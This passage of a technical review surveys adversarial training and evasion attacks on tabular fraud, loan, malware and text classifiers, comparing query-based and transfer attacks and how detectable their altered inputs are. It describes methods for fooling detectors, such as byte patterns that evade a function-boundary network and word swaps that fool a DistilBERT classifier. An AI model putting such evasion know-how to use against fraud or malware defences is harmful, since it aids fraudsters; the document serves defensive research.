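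An attack that ignored how the features depend on each other might raise a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. To produce that row in practice, someone would have to move seven other payments into the same 24 hours, which would change those payments' features too. Melo and colleagues instead change only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, time, card or location, and then recalculate the other features. If a payment drops from 100 to 50 and the card's total for the last hour was 1,200, the new total is 1,150. If the fraudster switches to another stolen card, the 24-hour count goes back to 1.

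Changing a payment's time is harder, because different payments then fall within the period. Exact recalculation would slow training, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new values. For large groups, such as all payments to a big online shop, they look up the average value at the new time. For small groups, they use regression models trained on examples with exactly recalculated values. They dropped the features that these models predicted badly, and the original fraud detector did about as well without them.

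Their budget measures cost to the fraudster instead of distance. After interviewing fraud experts, they assigned these costs:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

A budget of 30 is enough for the fraudster to change both the amount and the location in any way, but not enough for a new card. A budget of 100 is enough to make all the changes at once.

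Training starts from an ordinary boosted-tree model. In each round, the researchers select 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training set and attack them with a greedy search. The search tries a range of values for every feature, makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most, then repeats from the altered row. The researchers replace the original payments with the altered ones, and they add trees to the model until its performance on separate validation data stops improving. They then attack all the fraudulent payments in the validation data, and begin another round unless performance under attack has levelled off.

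Five per cent is roughly 10,000 payments per round if payments were spread evenly over the 20 weeks of data. Melo and colleagues also tried larger shares, which made the model robust in fewer rounds but led to similar final robustness and lower performance on unaltered payments. The best share probably depends on the model and the data. In the *TabularBench* experiments, Simonetto and colleagues attacked half of the genuine rows in every batch.

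Melo and colleagues measured performance only at settings where the model flags at most 1% of legitimate payments, so a model could not look robust just by flagging more payments. Moderate attacks cut the original model's performance by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. The hardened models performed much better under attack but lost 4% to 7% of performance on unaltered payments. The model trained with a budget of 30 withstood small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets did.

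All the test attacks made the same kinds of changes as the training attacks, and the researchers optimised them by querying the model under test. They did not test the model on examples built on a surrogate model.

### Why one round may not be enough

Training moves the decision boundary, so examples that fooled the old model may not show where the new one is weak. In *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with XDA, a neural network that finds where each function in a compiled program begins and ends. Security analysts need this information to reverse-engineer malware.

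The attack inserts four bytes after the end of a function, where the processor never runs them, so the program works as before. The researchers found effective byte patterns just by running XDA on many programs and looking at its mistakes. On programs containing these patterns, XDA had an F1 score of 0.198. The F1 score accounts for both missed functions and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

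Bundt and colleagues then fine-tuned XDA on programs with randomly chosen evasion patterns, and its score on such programs rose to 0.938. When they repeated the search against the hardened network, they found new four-byte patterns that lowered the score to 0.488. Patterns of three and eight bytes lowered it to 0.427 and 0.430. These scores are well above 0.198, so the training had some lasting effect, but a defender who tested only the old patterns would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The training also made XDA worse on programs without evasion patterns. On a set compiled with a common security option, its score fell from 0.924 to 0.810.

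On tabular data, one round of adversarial retraining can work very well or hardly at all. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained their loan model on valid adversarial examples, the MoEvA2 attack's success rate on rejected applications fell from 97.5% to 85.2%. On network traffic, retraining cut the attack's success rate to 0.8%.

### Three possible causes of a gap

These failures all involve new attacks on the hardened model itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead optimises the example on another model. In principle this should make no difference, because a model that withstands every change in the set $S$ does so however the attacker found the change.

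If a hardened model resists query-based attacks but not transfer attacks, there must therefore be a more specific reason:

- the search missed the worst cases within the budget
- the transfer examples lie outside the budget
- the model learned to recognise marks left by the training attack

A model can also be vulnerable because its network is too small or its training set is too narrow. But those problems would normally show up under query-based attacks too, so they do not by themselves explain a difference in robustness between query-based and transfer attacks.

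A query-based attack follows one path to the decision boundary and may never reach other weak areas. Suppose the search nearly always gets a loan approved by lowering the reported debt. After training, the model rejects those applications. A longer employment history combined with a different loan purpose might also lead to approval, but if the search seldom tries that combination, the training set will contain few examples of it. An attacker could still find it directly by following a surrogate model's gradient.

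**Examples outside the budget.** On the Twitter data, where the query-based attacks changed around 103 features, the transfer attacks that Itzhakev and colleagues ran changed only about 7. Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1, that the query-based attack changes each of its 103 features by 0.04, and that the transfer attack changes each of its 7 by 0.3. The straight-line distances are

$$\sqrt{103}\times 0.04 \approx 0.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{7}\times 0.3 \approx 0.79$$

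A budget of 0.5 covers the query-based example but not the transfer example, even though the transfer attack left almost all of the row's values unchanged. Even a perfect solution to the training problem with that budget would not guarantee that the model classifies the transfer example correctly.

The result depends on how the defender measures distance. A limit of 50 changed features would cover the transfer example but not the other one. Raising the straight-line budget to 0.8 would cover both, but the model would also have to withstand changes of nearly 0.08 to all 103 features at once, which could make it less accurate on ordinary rows.

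The step sizes of 0.04 and 0.3 are invented for illustration. In measurements on the Twitter and intensive-care data, the boundary attack generally moved rows further than the transfer attacks did, while HopSkipJump often moved them less. A budget based on HopSkipJump examples is therefore more likely to exclude transfer examples.

Mądry and colleagues trained image networks on examples from a one-step gradient-based attack, which shifts pixels up or down by a fixed amount. When the shifts were large, the networks overfitted to this narrow set of examples. They had no robustness to a multi-step attack and did poorly on ordinary images.

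Query-based attacks on tables could leave marks too. The boundary attack changes almost every feature, so a row might contain an income of 41,237 where most applicants would write 41,000. The repair step can add more marks, because a regression model's predictions vary less than real measurements. A model might learn to put rows with these marks in the "reject" class. A transfer example that changes only 7 of the 109 changeable features would mostly lack them.

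Training on an attack's particular traits helps a defender who knows which attack is coming, but a bank does not know this in advance. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) describes a winning entry built on such training. The entrants had no sample of the contest's adversarial data, so they wrote an approximate copy of the program that generated it and used the copy to produce large amounts of training data.

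### How each cause would show in tests

To tell the causes apart, a defender can run other searches within the same budget, measure how far the successful transfer examples are from their originals, and add the suspected marks to genuine rows.

| Cause of the gap | Stronger or different search, same budget | Successful transfer examples | Genuine rows with the marks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the worst cases | Robust accuracy falls | Inside the budget | Little change |
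| Examples lie outside the budget | Robust accuracy holds | Outside the budget | Little change |
| Model learned the marks | Robust accuracy falls if the new attack leaves no such marks | Inside the budget | Many more errors |

A defender can sometimes discover that a search is weak by running it for longer. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) reports results on undefended models for CAPGD, a gradient-based attack that respects feature constraints. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 100 cut one loan model's robust accuracy from 13.7% to 9.2%, so a defender who stopped at 10 steps would have missed some of the model's weak points.

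More steps do not always help, though. For a network called VIME on botnet traffic, robust accuracy under CAPGD stayed at 95.1% as the number of steps increased. In the *TabularBench* experiments, Simonetto and colleagues attacked the same type of network on the same dataset with CAPGD combined with MoEvA2's genetic search, and robust accuracy was only 40.8%. The two studies may have used different settings, but the large gap suggests that a stable result under one attack is weak evidence that no worst cases remain.

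If the budget is the problem, robust accuracy should hold up to the training budget and fall beyond it. Mądry and colleagues saw this on handwritten digits with a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network did as well or better against smaller changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after 0.3. A defender can plot robust accuracy against the size of the change for a tabular model, and mark the distances of the transfer examples that succeeded.

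To check for learned marks, the bank can take genuine applications that deserve approval and shift every changeable feature up or down at random by a tiny amount. Changes this small should hardly affect the decisions. If the model now rejects many of the applications, it has probably learned to treat the shifts as a sign of an attack.

A model can remain vulnerable after adversarial training for more than one reason. The three-byte and eight-byte patterns that fooled XDA were outside the set of changes it had trained on. The new four-byte patterns were inside that set, so either the first search had missed them or the network had memorised the patterns it was shown, but the reported scores are not enough to tell which.

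## Comparing the training examples with transfer attacks

The warning that training on query-based examples may leave gaps comes from an experiment that did not test adversarial training. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked undefended models with two query-based attacks and five versions of a transfer attack, then checked the altered rows for coherence, meaning how well they kept the relations found in real data. On two of the three datasets, rows from the boundary attack were much less coherent than rows from most of the transfer attacks. Rows from HopSkipJump, the other query-based attack, were much closer in coherence to the transfer attack rows.

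### Data and target models

The three datasets differ most in how much of a row an attacker can change.

| Dataset | Rows | Rarer class | Features | Changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 4,971 | 544 hateful users | 115 | 109 |
| Intensive-care patients | 83,978 | 7,915 patients who died | 74 | 45 |
| Video streams | 54,825 | 10,000 high-resolution streams | 23 | 9 |

The targets were a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees: gradient boosting, XGBoost and LightGBM. Their accuracy on unaltered rows was 88% to 92% on the Twitter data, 77% to 80% on the intensive-care data and 98% to 99% on the video data. The surrogate was a neural network with similar accuracy.

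Itzhakev and colleagues attacked only rows that both the target and the surrogate had classified correctly, so that any later mistake was due to the attack. This excluded 31% of the intensive-care test rows. They drew 182 Twitter users, 1,000 patients and 1,000 video streams from the remaining rows, with equal numbers from each class.

### How the transfer attack alters a row

The attack follows a design by Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*. They wanted to use gradients on tables that contain categories, where a derivative with respect to a feature such as loan purpose has no clear meaning. Their surrogate combines an embedding network, which turns each row into a short list of numbers, with a classifier that predicts the label from that list. The list is meant to capture how features go together, so that similar rows get similar lists. Both parts have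 usable gradients, even if the target is a tree ensemble.

In the version that Itzhakev and colleagues used, the list has 16 numbers. The attacker looks for the altered row $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{adv}(x',x,y) = -\mathrm{BCE}(M'(x'),y) + \alpha\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2$$

where $M'$ is the surrogate, $\phi$ is the embedding network and $\alpha$ is 1. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the surrogate gives the correct label $y$ a lower probability. The first term therefore rewards fooling the surrogate, and the second penalises moving far from the original row in the embedding.

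Suppose the correct label for a loan application is "reject". One altered version lowers the surrogate's probability of "reject" to 0.4 and moves the embedding by 0.3, for a loss of $\ln 0.4 + 0.3 \approx -0.62$. Another lowers the probability to 0.2 but moves the embedding by 1.5, for a loss of $\ln 0.2 + 1.5 \approx -0.11$. The attacker prefers the first version because its loss is lower, even though the second reduces the probability of "reject" more.

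The second term protects coherence only indirectly. The embedding's sixteen numbers can't capture everything about 115 features, so the attack can break a relation missing from the embedding without increasing this term. Mathov and colleagues define the goal more strictly, requiring the altered row to have a probability above some minimum among genuine rows with the same true label. For example, a record with a year of birth after the year of death would fail. The loss above doesn't include this probability.

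The attack also limits how many features it changes:

1. Rank the features by their SHAP values.
2. Select the two highest-ranked changeable features not yet used, along with closely correlated ones.
3. Use the gradient of the loss to change the selected features.
4. Clip, round, freeze and repair the row, as in the adapted query-based attacks.
5. Stop if the surrogate misclassifies the row. Otherwise, return to step 2 and select more features.

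Four versions of the attack rank the features with different tree ensembles, which the attacker trains for this purpose. The fifth selects features at random. Mathov and colleagues had already aimed to change few features, because features in tables often describe tangible facts, such as a salary, that someone would have to falsify in real life.

On the intensive-care data, the transfer attacks and the query-based attacks repaired the four dependent features with the same regression models, which were boosted trees trained on the same data as the surrogate. The repairs are therefore unlikely to explain why one kind of attack was more coherent than the other. Itzhakev and colleagues saw no need for such repairs on the other two datasets. There, the transfer attacks still had the embedding term and the correlated features to keep the values in a row consistent with each other, while the query-based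 attacks had only rules about individual features.

### How the researchers measured coherence

Itzhakev and colleagues treated an altered row as incoherent if an anomaly detector could tell it apart from genuine rows. They ran two detectors on the feature values.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features until each row is alone. A typical row has many close neighbours, so it takes many splits to separate. An application with an unusually high income, or an unusual combination of income and debt, tends to be separated after only a few.

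An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode and rebuild genuine rows. It should do worse on rows unlike these, so a large rebuilding error suggests an anomaly. The researchers set the error threshold at the mean error on genuine validation rows plus two standard deviations. If the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.03, the autoencoder flags every row with an error above 0.16.

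Their autoencoder may have been a weak detector. Its hidden layer had 64 neurons, more than the 23 features in the video data, so it could learn to copy almost any row, normal or not.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each class and checked each altered row with the detector for the class that the target model had assigned to it, a method they call class-specific anomaly detection. Suppose an applicant with a low income and high debts changes one entry and the model approves the loan. The application stands out among approved applications but not among all applications, since many people have low incomes and high debts.

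The transfer attack was designed to meet a different standard. Mathov and colleagues check whether the row is plausible for its true class, while the class-specific detectors check whether it is plausible for the class the model wrongly predicted. The detectors' check is more useful to a bank, which knows what its model predicted but not whether the applicant will default. However, honest applications that the model misclassifies may also look odd for their predicted class.

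For the final check, the researchers examined how the target reached its decision. They recorded the lowest and highest SHAP values among genuine training rows for each class and feature. They flagged an altered row if at least one of its SHAP values fell outside the range for its predicted class. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) had earlier detected altered images by training a detector on the SHAP values of neurons near the end of an image network.

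### What the detectors flagged

The query-based attacks succeeded far more often on the first two datasets. The ranges below cover the four targets. A transfer attack counts as successful only if it fooled both the surrogate and the target.

| Dataset | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer, random features | Transfer, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 100% | 100% | 3–14% | 20–86% |
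| Intensive-care patients | 99–100% | 98–99% | 8–21% | 16–49% |
| Video streams | 66–83% | 50–68% | about 50% | about 50% |

The choice of features made a big difference on the Twitter data. Against gradient boosting, the transfer attack succeeded on 13.7% of rows with random features and on 85.7% with features ranked by a random forest. The choice made almost no difference on the video data, probably because an attacker could change only nine features. All five transfer attacks succeeded against the random forest on exactly 50.0% of the video streams. Half of the attacked streams came from each class, so the attacks may have always worked on one class and never on the other.

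The isolation forest flagged these shares of the successful examples:

| Dataset | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer, random features | Transfer, important features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 100% | about 50% or less | 14–29% | up to 20% |
| Intensive-care patients | 95–97% | 20–30% | 50–65% | below 30% |
| Video streams | at most 20–25% | slightly lower | near 0% | near 0% |

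Itzhakev and colleagues matched the isolation forest's false positive rates to the autoencoder's, which ranged from 0.07% to 4.99% depending on the dataset and class.

The boundary attack's examples were easy to spot on the first two datasets, but those from HopSkipJump, another query-based attack, were not. On the intensive-care data, the isolation forest flagged HopSkipJump's examples about as often as the transfer examples with important features, and much less often than those with random features. It therefore matters which of the two attacks a bank uses to generate its training examples.

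The autoencoder generally flagged fewer query-based examples. On the Twitter data, it caught all of the boundary attack's examples in one class and none in the other, or half overall. On the intensive-care data, it caught 50% to 78% of the boundary attack's examples and rarely more than 15% of HopSkipJump's.

### Mixed results from the SHAP check

The SHAP check did not consistently favour either kind of attack. The last column gives the lowest and highest figures among the five transfer attacks.

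| Dataset and target | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | Transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, gradient boosting | 100.0% | 96.7% | 25.6–100.0% |
| Twitter, LightGBM | 58.2% | 78.0% | 40.5–79.7% |
| Twitter, XGBoost | 26.4% | 67.6% | 22.0–92.1% |
| Twitter, random forest | 63.2% | 30.8% | 50.0–100.0% |
| Intensive care, gradient boosting | 29.0% | 19.4% | 1.8–10.8% |
| Intensive care, LightGBM | 4.1% | 3.9% | 2.4–22.3% |
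| Intensive care, XGBoost | 3.5% | 6.0% | 3.3–6.5% |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0–4.0% |
| Video, gradient boosting | 5.3% | 9.4% | 0.4–90.3% |
| Video, LightGBM | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.6–3.4% |
| Video, XGBoost | 38.9% | 25.2% | 0.4–31.5% |
| Video, random forest | 66.6% | 87.6% | 0.0–79.0% |

In 18 of the 24 comparisons, the figure for the query-based attack lies within the range for the transfer attacks. Itzhakev and colleagues write that query-based attacks had substantially higher SHAP anomaly rates on the Twitter and intensive-care data, but these figures show no such consistent pattern.

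The Twitter results for XGBoost are the clearest exception. The isolation forest flagged every boundary-attack example, but the SHAP check flagged only 26.4% of them. The SHAP check flagged 92.1% of the examples from the transfer attack that ranked features by gradient boosting. One likely reason is that the boundary attack spreads its changes over almost the whole row, so no single feature has to contribute an unusual amount to the prediction. The transfer attack changes only about 7 features, which together have to reverse the decision.

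Some of these flags may be false alarms, but the SHAP results don't include a rate for new genuine rows. If a class has $N$ training rows and no ties, the chance that a new row falls outside the range on a given feature is $2/(N+1)$. The Twitter training data contained about 408 different hateful users, so with 115 features, a new hateful user would average $115 \times 2/409 \approx 0.56$ features outside the range. The real figure is probably lower, because tree ensembles produce many ties. Even so, the boundary attack's examples against XGBoost averaged only 0.4 such features.

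The same problem affects the claim that class-specific ranges detect attacks better than one range for all classes. The class-specific check flagged more examples in 69 of 84 comparisons, but the range for one class always lies inside the range for all classes. The narrower range should therefore always flag at least as many rows, including genuine ones. It flagged fewer in nine comparisons, so those figures must come from a somewhat different calculation. A defender would have to compare the two checks at the same false positive rate to find out whether the class-specific one is better.

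### Does lower coherence mean a gap in robustness?

Itzhakev and colleagues measured the coherence of the examples but not the effect of training on them. It is therefore still a hypothesis that a model trained on less coherent examples stays vulnerable to more coherent ones.

A model could plausibly learn to recognise strange combinations of features, just as it can learn other marks of an attack. But the same training could teach it to rely less on any entry that is easy to falsify, which would also help against coherent examples. The bank can't use an anomaly detector to find out which of these its model has learned.

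The coherence measurements are also hard to compare across attacks, because the researchers scored only the examples that succeeded, and the attacks succeeded on different rows. Suppose 40 of 100 applications are close to the decision boundary and need only small changes, while the other 60 need large ones. A detector flags 10% of the altered applications in the first group and 80% in the second, whichever attack produced them. If a query-based attack succeeds on all 100, the detector flags $4 + 48 = 52$ of them, or 52%. If a transfer attack succeeds only on the 40 easy ones, the detector flags 4, or 10%. The transfer attack looks far more coherent, even though the detector flags both attacks at the same rate on the same applications.

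In the Twitter results, the transfer attack with random features fooled the random forest on five of 182 users (2.7%). The SHAP check flagged all five, but we can't conclude much about the attack in general from so few examples.

The number of changed features is another possible explanation. The transfer attacks start from the original row and add a few features at a time, while both query-based attacks start from a random row. A query-based attack that also starts from the original row, or that moves features back one at a time, might produce equally coherent examples. MoEvA2 and the attack by Kazoom and colleagues work in these ways, but the comparison included neither.

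The boundary attack may also have stopped too soon. On the Twitter and intensive-care data, where its search ended early, the isolation forest flagged nearly all of its examples as anomalous. On the video data, where it ran for much longer, the isolation forest flagged at most a quarter. The longer search may not be the reason, because the video data also have far fewer changeable features. A defender could settle this by running the attack for longer on the same rows.

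The word "transfer" describes how an attacker delivers an example, not how they found it. An attacker could run HopSkipJump on a surrogate and send the result to the target once. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports transfer attacks whose examples came from a search combining gradients with MoEvA2's genetic algorithm. Examples built on TabICL, a neural network pretrained on many tables, reduced an XGBoost model's robust accuracy to 56.7% on intensive-care data, though success varied widely between pairs of models. The coherence of the examples probably depends more on the search method than on whether the attacker ran it on the target or a surrogate.

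### Training rows that both models may have seen

The way Itzhakev and colleagues prepared their data may have helped the transfer attacks. They balanced the classes by duplicating rows of the rarer class in the training data before dividing it between the target and the surrogate, so copies of the same row could end up in both models' data.

Before duplication, the Twitter training data would have contained about 408 hateful users and 3,320 other users. Balancing the classes takes about eight copies of each hateful user and gives 6,640 rows. Half of that is 3,320, exactly the reported size of each training set. If the split was random, the chance that all eight copies of a user went to the same half is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or less than 1%, so nearly every hateful user in the target's training data would also have been in the surrogate's.

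The overlap is an inference from the described method, and the researchers did not measure it. They assume that the attacker has no access to the target's training data, which would not hold for the rarer class. A surrogate trained on data from the same hateful users is more likely to make the same mistakes as the target, so transfer attacks might succeed less often for an attacker without that data. The effect on coherence is harder to predict. The test rows are not affected, because the researchers set them aside before duplicating anything.

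### Other measurements of detectability

If transfer examples are coherent because attackers use gradients to build them, other gradient-based attacks should also produce coherent rows. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such attacks on 11 datasets and four models, with full access to the models. It included no query-based attacks, so its results are evidence about the role of gradients but not about how query-based attacks compare with transfer attacks.

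Their outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how features vary together:

$$MD(x') = \sqrt{(x'-\mu)^\top V^{-1}(x'-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row and $V$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair is related. Suppose income and credit limit have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of about 1.0. An applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on credit limit has a distance of about 4.5. The usual 95% threshold for two features is 2.45, so only the second applicant counts as an outlier, even though both applicants are one standard deviation from average on each feature.

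FGSM, BIM and PGD produced outliers nearly 100% of the time on Adult, a set of census records, and COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. These three attacks limit the largest change to any one feature and tend to change many features at once. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that fools the model. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced outliers in 14% to 34% of cases on Adult and 6% to 9% on COMPAS. DeepFool produced them in 20% to 46% of cases on Adult and 22% to 51% on COMPAS.

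Using gradients is clearly not enough to make a row coherent. Searching for a small change seems to matter more, and HopSkipJump also does this, which may be why its examples were hard to detect. But attacks that search for small changes can fail more often. He et al. found that many of the Carlini–Wagner attack's examples were hard to notice but did not fool the model.

The pattern doesn't hold for every dataset. On a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, even DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack produced outliers 67% to 93% of the time. On a set of speech sounds with only five features, BIM's rate was as low as 11% against one model. An attack can also change few features and still produce many outliers. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 features, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed only 5% to 28% of the features, but 20% to 79% of its examples were outliers.

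*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to produce coherent rows. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress genuine rows into a few numbers and generate new rows from such numbers. The attack changes the compressed numbers, and the network converts the result back into a full row. On Adult, the outlier rate was between 9% and 17%, compared with between 78% and 90% for ordinary gradient-based attacks.

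The new attack also fooled the models less often. Against one network on the Adult dataset, FGSM succeeded on 95.8% of rows and the new attack on 51.0%. The researchers combine the two measures by multiplying the success rate by the share of examples that are not outliers, which gives FGSM about 21% and the new attack about 43%. On a set of 1,000 German loan records, the new attack succeeded only 9% to 13% of the time. The researchers think this dataset was too small to train the autoencoder well.

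The outlier test in this study favours the new attack, because it measures distance using the compressed numbers from the same autoencoder that the attack uses. The threshold may also be too lenient, because the published formula compares the distance with a chi-squared value instead of the usual threshold, which is the square root of that value. For eight compressed numbers, the published threshold is 15.5 and the usual one is 3.9. If the researchers' code follows the formula, the test would miss many outliers.

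Results for the same dataset can therefore differ a lot between studies. On a set of electricity-market records, the ordinary gradient-based attacks produced no outliers by this test, while *TabAttackBench* reported outlier rates of 60% to 88%. The studies also scaled the features differently and used different perturbation budgets. A bank can't use published results to determine how coherent an attack will be on its own data.

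### A comparison a defender can run

To compare its own training examples with transfer examples more fairly, a bank mainly needs to use the same original rows for both attacks, keep the surrogate's data separate, and measure false alarms.

1. Divide the genuine applications into four parts before duplicating any rows. Use one to train the target, one to train the surrogate, one to fit the anomaly detectors and one for testing. Keep part of the detector data aside for setting thresholds.
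2. Choose test applications that the target classifies correctly. Attack each one with the query-based attack planned for training and with at least two different transfer attacks. Apply the same rules and repairs in every attack.
3. Query the target with each finished row and record every failure.
4. Fit an isolation forest for each class. Set its threshold so that it flags a fixed share of new genuine rows, such as 3%, and check separately how many honest mistakes by the model it flags.
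5. Compare the attacks only on applications where both succeeded. Count how often the detector flags just the query-based version and how often it flags just the transfer version.
6. Repeat the comparison with examples that change similar numbers of features.
7. Run the SHAP check with a threshold that gives the same false positive rate.

Suppose both attacks succeed on 150 applications, and the detector flags only the query-based version for 60 of them and only the transfer version for 12. If the two attacks produced equally coherent examples, these 72 cases would split roughly evenly, so the uneven split is strong evidence that the query-based examples are less coherent. The bank can ignore the other 78 applications, where the detector flagged both versions or neither, because they don't show which attack's examples are less coherent.

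A bank with a tree ensemble can add a detector for altered applications. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) describes one that uses the combination of outputs from all the trees. An altered application may get a normal output from each tree, but the combination may be one that rarely occurs with genuine applications. The method outperformed several other detectors on boosted trees, random forests and a type of ensemble designed to be robust.

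The bank can then adjust its training attack. If the difference shrinks when the boundary attack runs for longer, the original search was too short. If it disappears in step 6, the number of changed features was probably the cause, and the bank can switch to a query-based attack that changes fewer features. If a difference remains after both changes, the bank should check which relations the flagged rows break, such as the one between income and reported job, and add those relations to the rules the attack must follow.

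## What tests on tabular, text and malware models show

Each experiment in the table below trained a model on one attack and tested it on a different one. None ran the most direct test, which would be to train a model on query-based examples and then attack it with coherent examples built on a surrogate. A few came close to the test a bank would want.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before training | After training |
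|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan network | C-PGD (gradient-based) | MoEvA2 (query-based) | Attack success | 97.48% | 94.90% |
| Loan network | MoEvA2 (query-based) | C-PGD (gradient-based) | Attack success | 9.85% | 2.70% |
| Film-review classifier | Misspellings (query-based) | Synonyms (query-based) | Robust accuracy | 12.22% | 19.57% |
| Malware detector | MoEvA2 (query-based) | AIMED (query-based) | Robust accuracy | 76.25% | 75.75% |
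| Botnet detector | PGD (gradient-based, invalid rows) | FENCE (gradient-based, valid rows) | Robust accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Phishing detector | Gradient-based | MoEvA2 (query-based) | Robust accuracy | 23.6% | 56.3% |
| Phishing detector | Gradient-based | Transfer | Robust accuracy | 39.7% | 89.5% |

Protection against a new attack ranged from complete to none. The loan results come from Simonetto and colleagues, the phishing results from *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, and the rest from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

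### Query-based training against a gradient-based attack

Simonetto and colleagues retrained one copy of their loan network on examples from C-PGD, which follows the network's gradient, and another on examples from MoEvA2, which only queries it. Both copies were trained on the same number of examples, made from the same loan applications. The researchers then ran both attacks on each copy.

| Loan network | C-PGD success | MoEvA2 success |
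|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9.85% | 97.48% |
| Retrained on C-PGD examples | 8.78% | 94.90% |
| Retrained on MoEvA2 examples | 2.70% | 85.20% |

Training on MoEvA2 examples protected the network against both attacks better than training on C-PGD examples did, even though the MoEvA2-trained network had not seen C-PGD examples in training. Out of 4,000 rejected applications, C-PGD fooled the undefended network on about 394, the network trained on C-PGD examples on about 351, and the network trained on MoEvA2 examples on about 108.

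This is encouraging for a defender who trains on query-based examples, but C-PGD had full access to the hardened network, so it was not a transfer attack. That access normally makes an attack stronger, so running C-PGD on a surrogate would probably have worked even less often. However, a transfer attacker could choose a better attack than C-PGD. MoEvA2 still found valid adversarial examples against the hardened network for 85% of the applications. The experiment did not test whether examples built on a surrogate would also fool that network.

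Resistance to C-PGD is also a poor measure of safety. As a separate defence, Simonetto and colleagues added yes-or-no features to the loan data. Each one is "yes" if exactly one of two original features is at or above its average. An attacker who raises an income from below average to above average must also flip every added feature that involves income, and C-PGD can't get a useful gradient from that rule. C-PGD's success rate fell to zero, while MoEvA2 still succeeded on 80.43% of applications.

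Some of MoEvA2's remaining success may come from the perturbation budget, which was four times as large in the tests as in training. Expanding the training set to include applications that C-PGD could not fool lowered MoEvA2's success rate only from 85.2% to 82.0%. Retraining did slow the attack, which took about 100 generations to fool the retrained network on 84% of applications, compared with 12 for the undefended network.

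Simonetto and colleagues also retrained random forests on MoEvA2 examples and attacked them with MoEvA2 again.

| Random forest | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 41.51% | 3.90% |
| Phishing addresses | 31.89% | 22.14% |
| Botnet traffic | 5.41% | 4.67% |
| Malware | 39.30% | 37.69% |

Adversarial training made the loan forest much harder to fool but hardly changed the malware forest. A forest that can't withstand the attack used in its training has little protection to carry over to transfer attacks.

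### Misspellings and synonyms

Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiment bears on Itzhakev and colleagues' warning about coherence. The experiment used three attacks that need only a classifier's outputs to find the words that influence it most.

DeepWordBug changes letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which might give "faintly executed comedy". PWWS also uses synonyms but chooses the words differently. A proofreading service filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's, so DeepWordBug's examples are easier to detect, as the boundary attack's rows were on the Twitter data.

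The researchers trained one version of DistilBERT, a small language model, on examples from DeepWordBug and another on examples from TextFooler. They then attacked both with PWWS, which neither had been trained on. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Texts | No defence | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
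| News articles | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings gave only 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. Training for 20 epochs instead of 5 did not close the gap.

Dyrmishi and colleagues think the misspelled texts cover too little of the area around the decision boundary. They measured spread by adding up the distances of each attack's examples from the centre of the group. The total was 72% higher for TextFooler than for DeepWordBug on positive film reviews, but only 6% higher on inoffensive tweets. This total also grows with the number of successful examples, so it measures spread only roughly.

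These results fit the warning about coherence, but they also have a simpler explanation. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words with synonyms, so training a classifier on one attack exposes it to almost the same changes as the other makes. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to train a classifier on clumsy synonyms and test it on fluent ones.

### Malware detectors

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a similar test on a random forest that detects Windows malware. They wanted to protect it from the AIMED attack, which runs each edited malware file in an isolated machine to check that it still works, then queries the detector. They retrained the forest on examples that each of four attacks made from 1,500 malware files.

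| Training examples | Accuracy on unaltered files | Robust accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.60% | 76.25% |
| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

MoEvA2 and AIMED both query the detector and both use a genetic algorithm, yet training on one gave no protection against the other. Using 6,000 files instead of 1,500 did not help. All the MoEvA2 examples satisfied the written constraints, compared with 2% of those from the version without constraints, but the forest did no better with them. However, a row could satisfy the constraints without corresponding to any real program, whereas every AIMED example was a working file.

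The attacks changed different features. The detector uses 24,222 features, including which system functions a program imports and how often each byte value occurs. MoEvA2 changed only the byte frequencies, so training a forest on its examples did not expose it to altered imports. AIMED changed both the byte frequencies and many of the imports, and it altered 266 features in every example.

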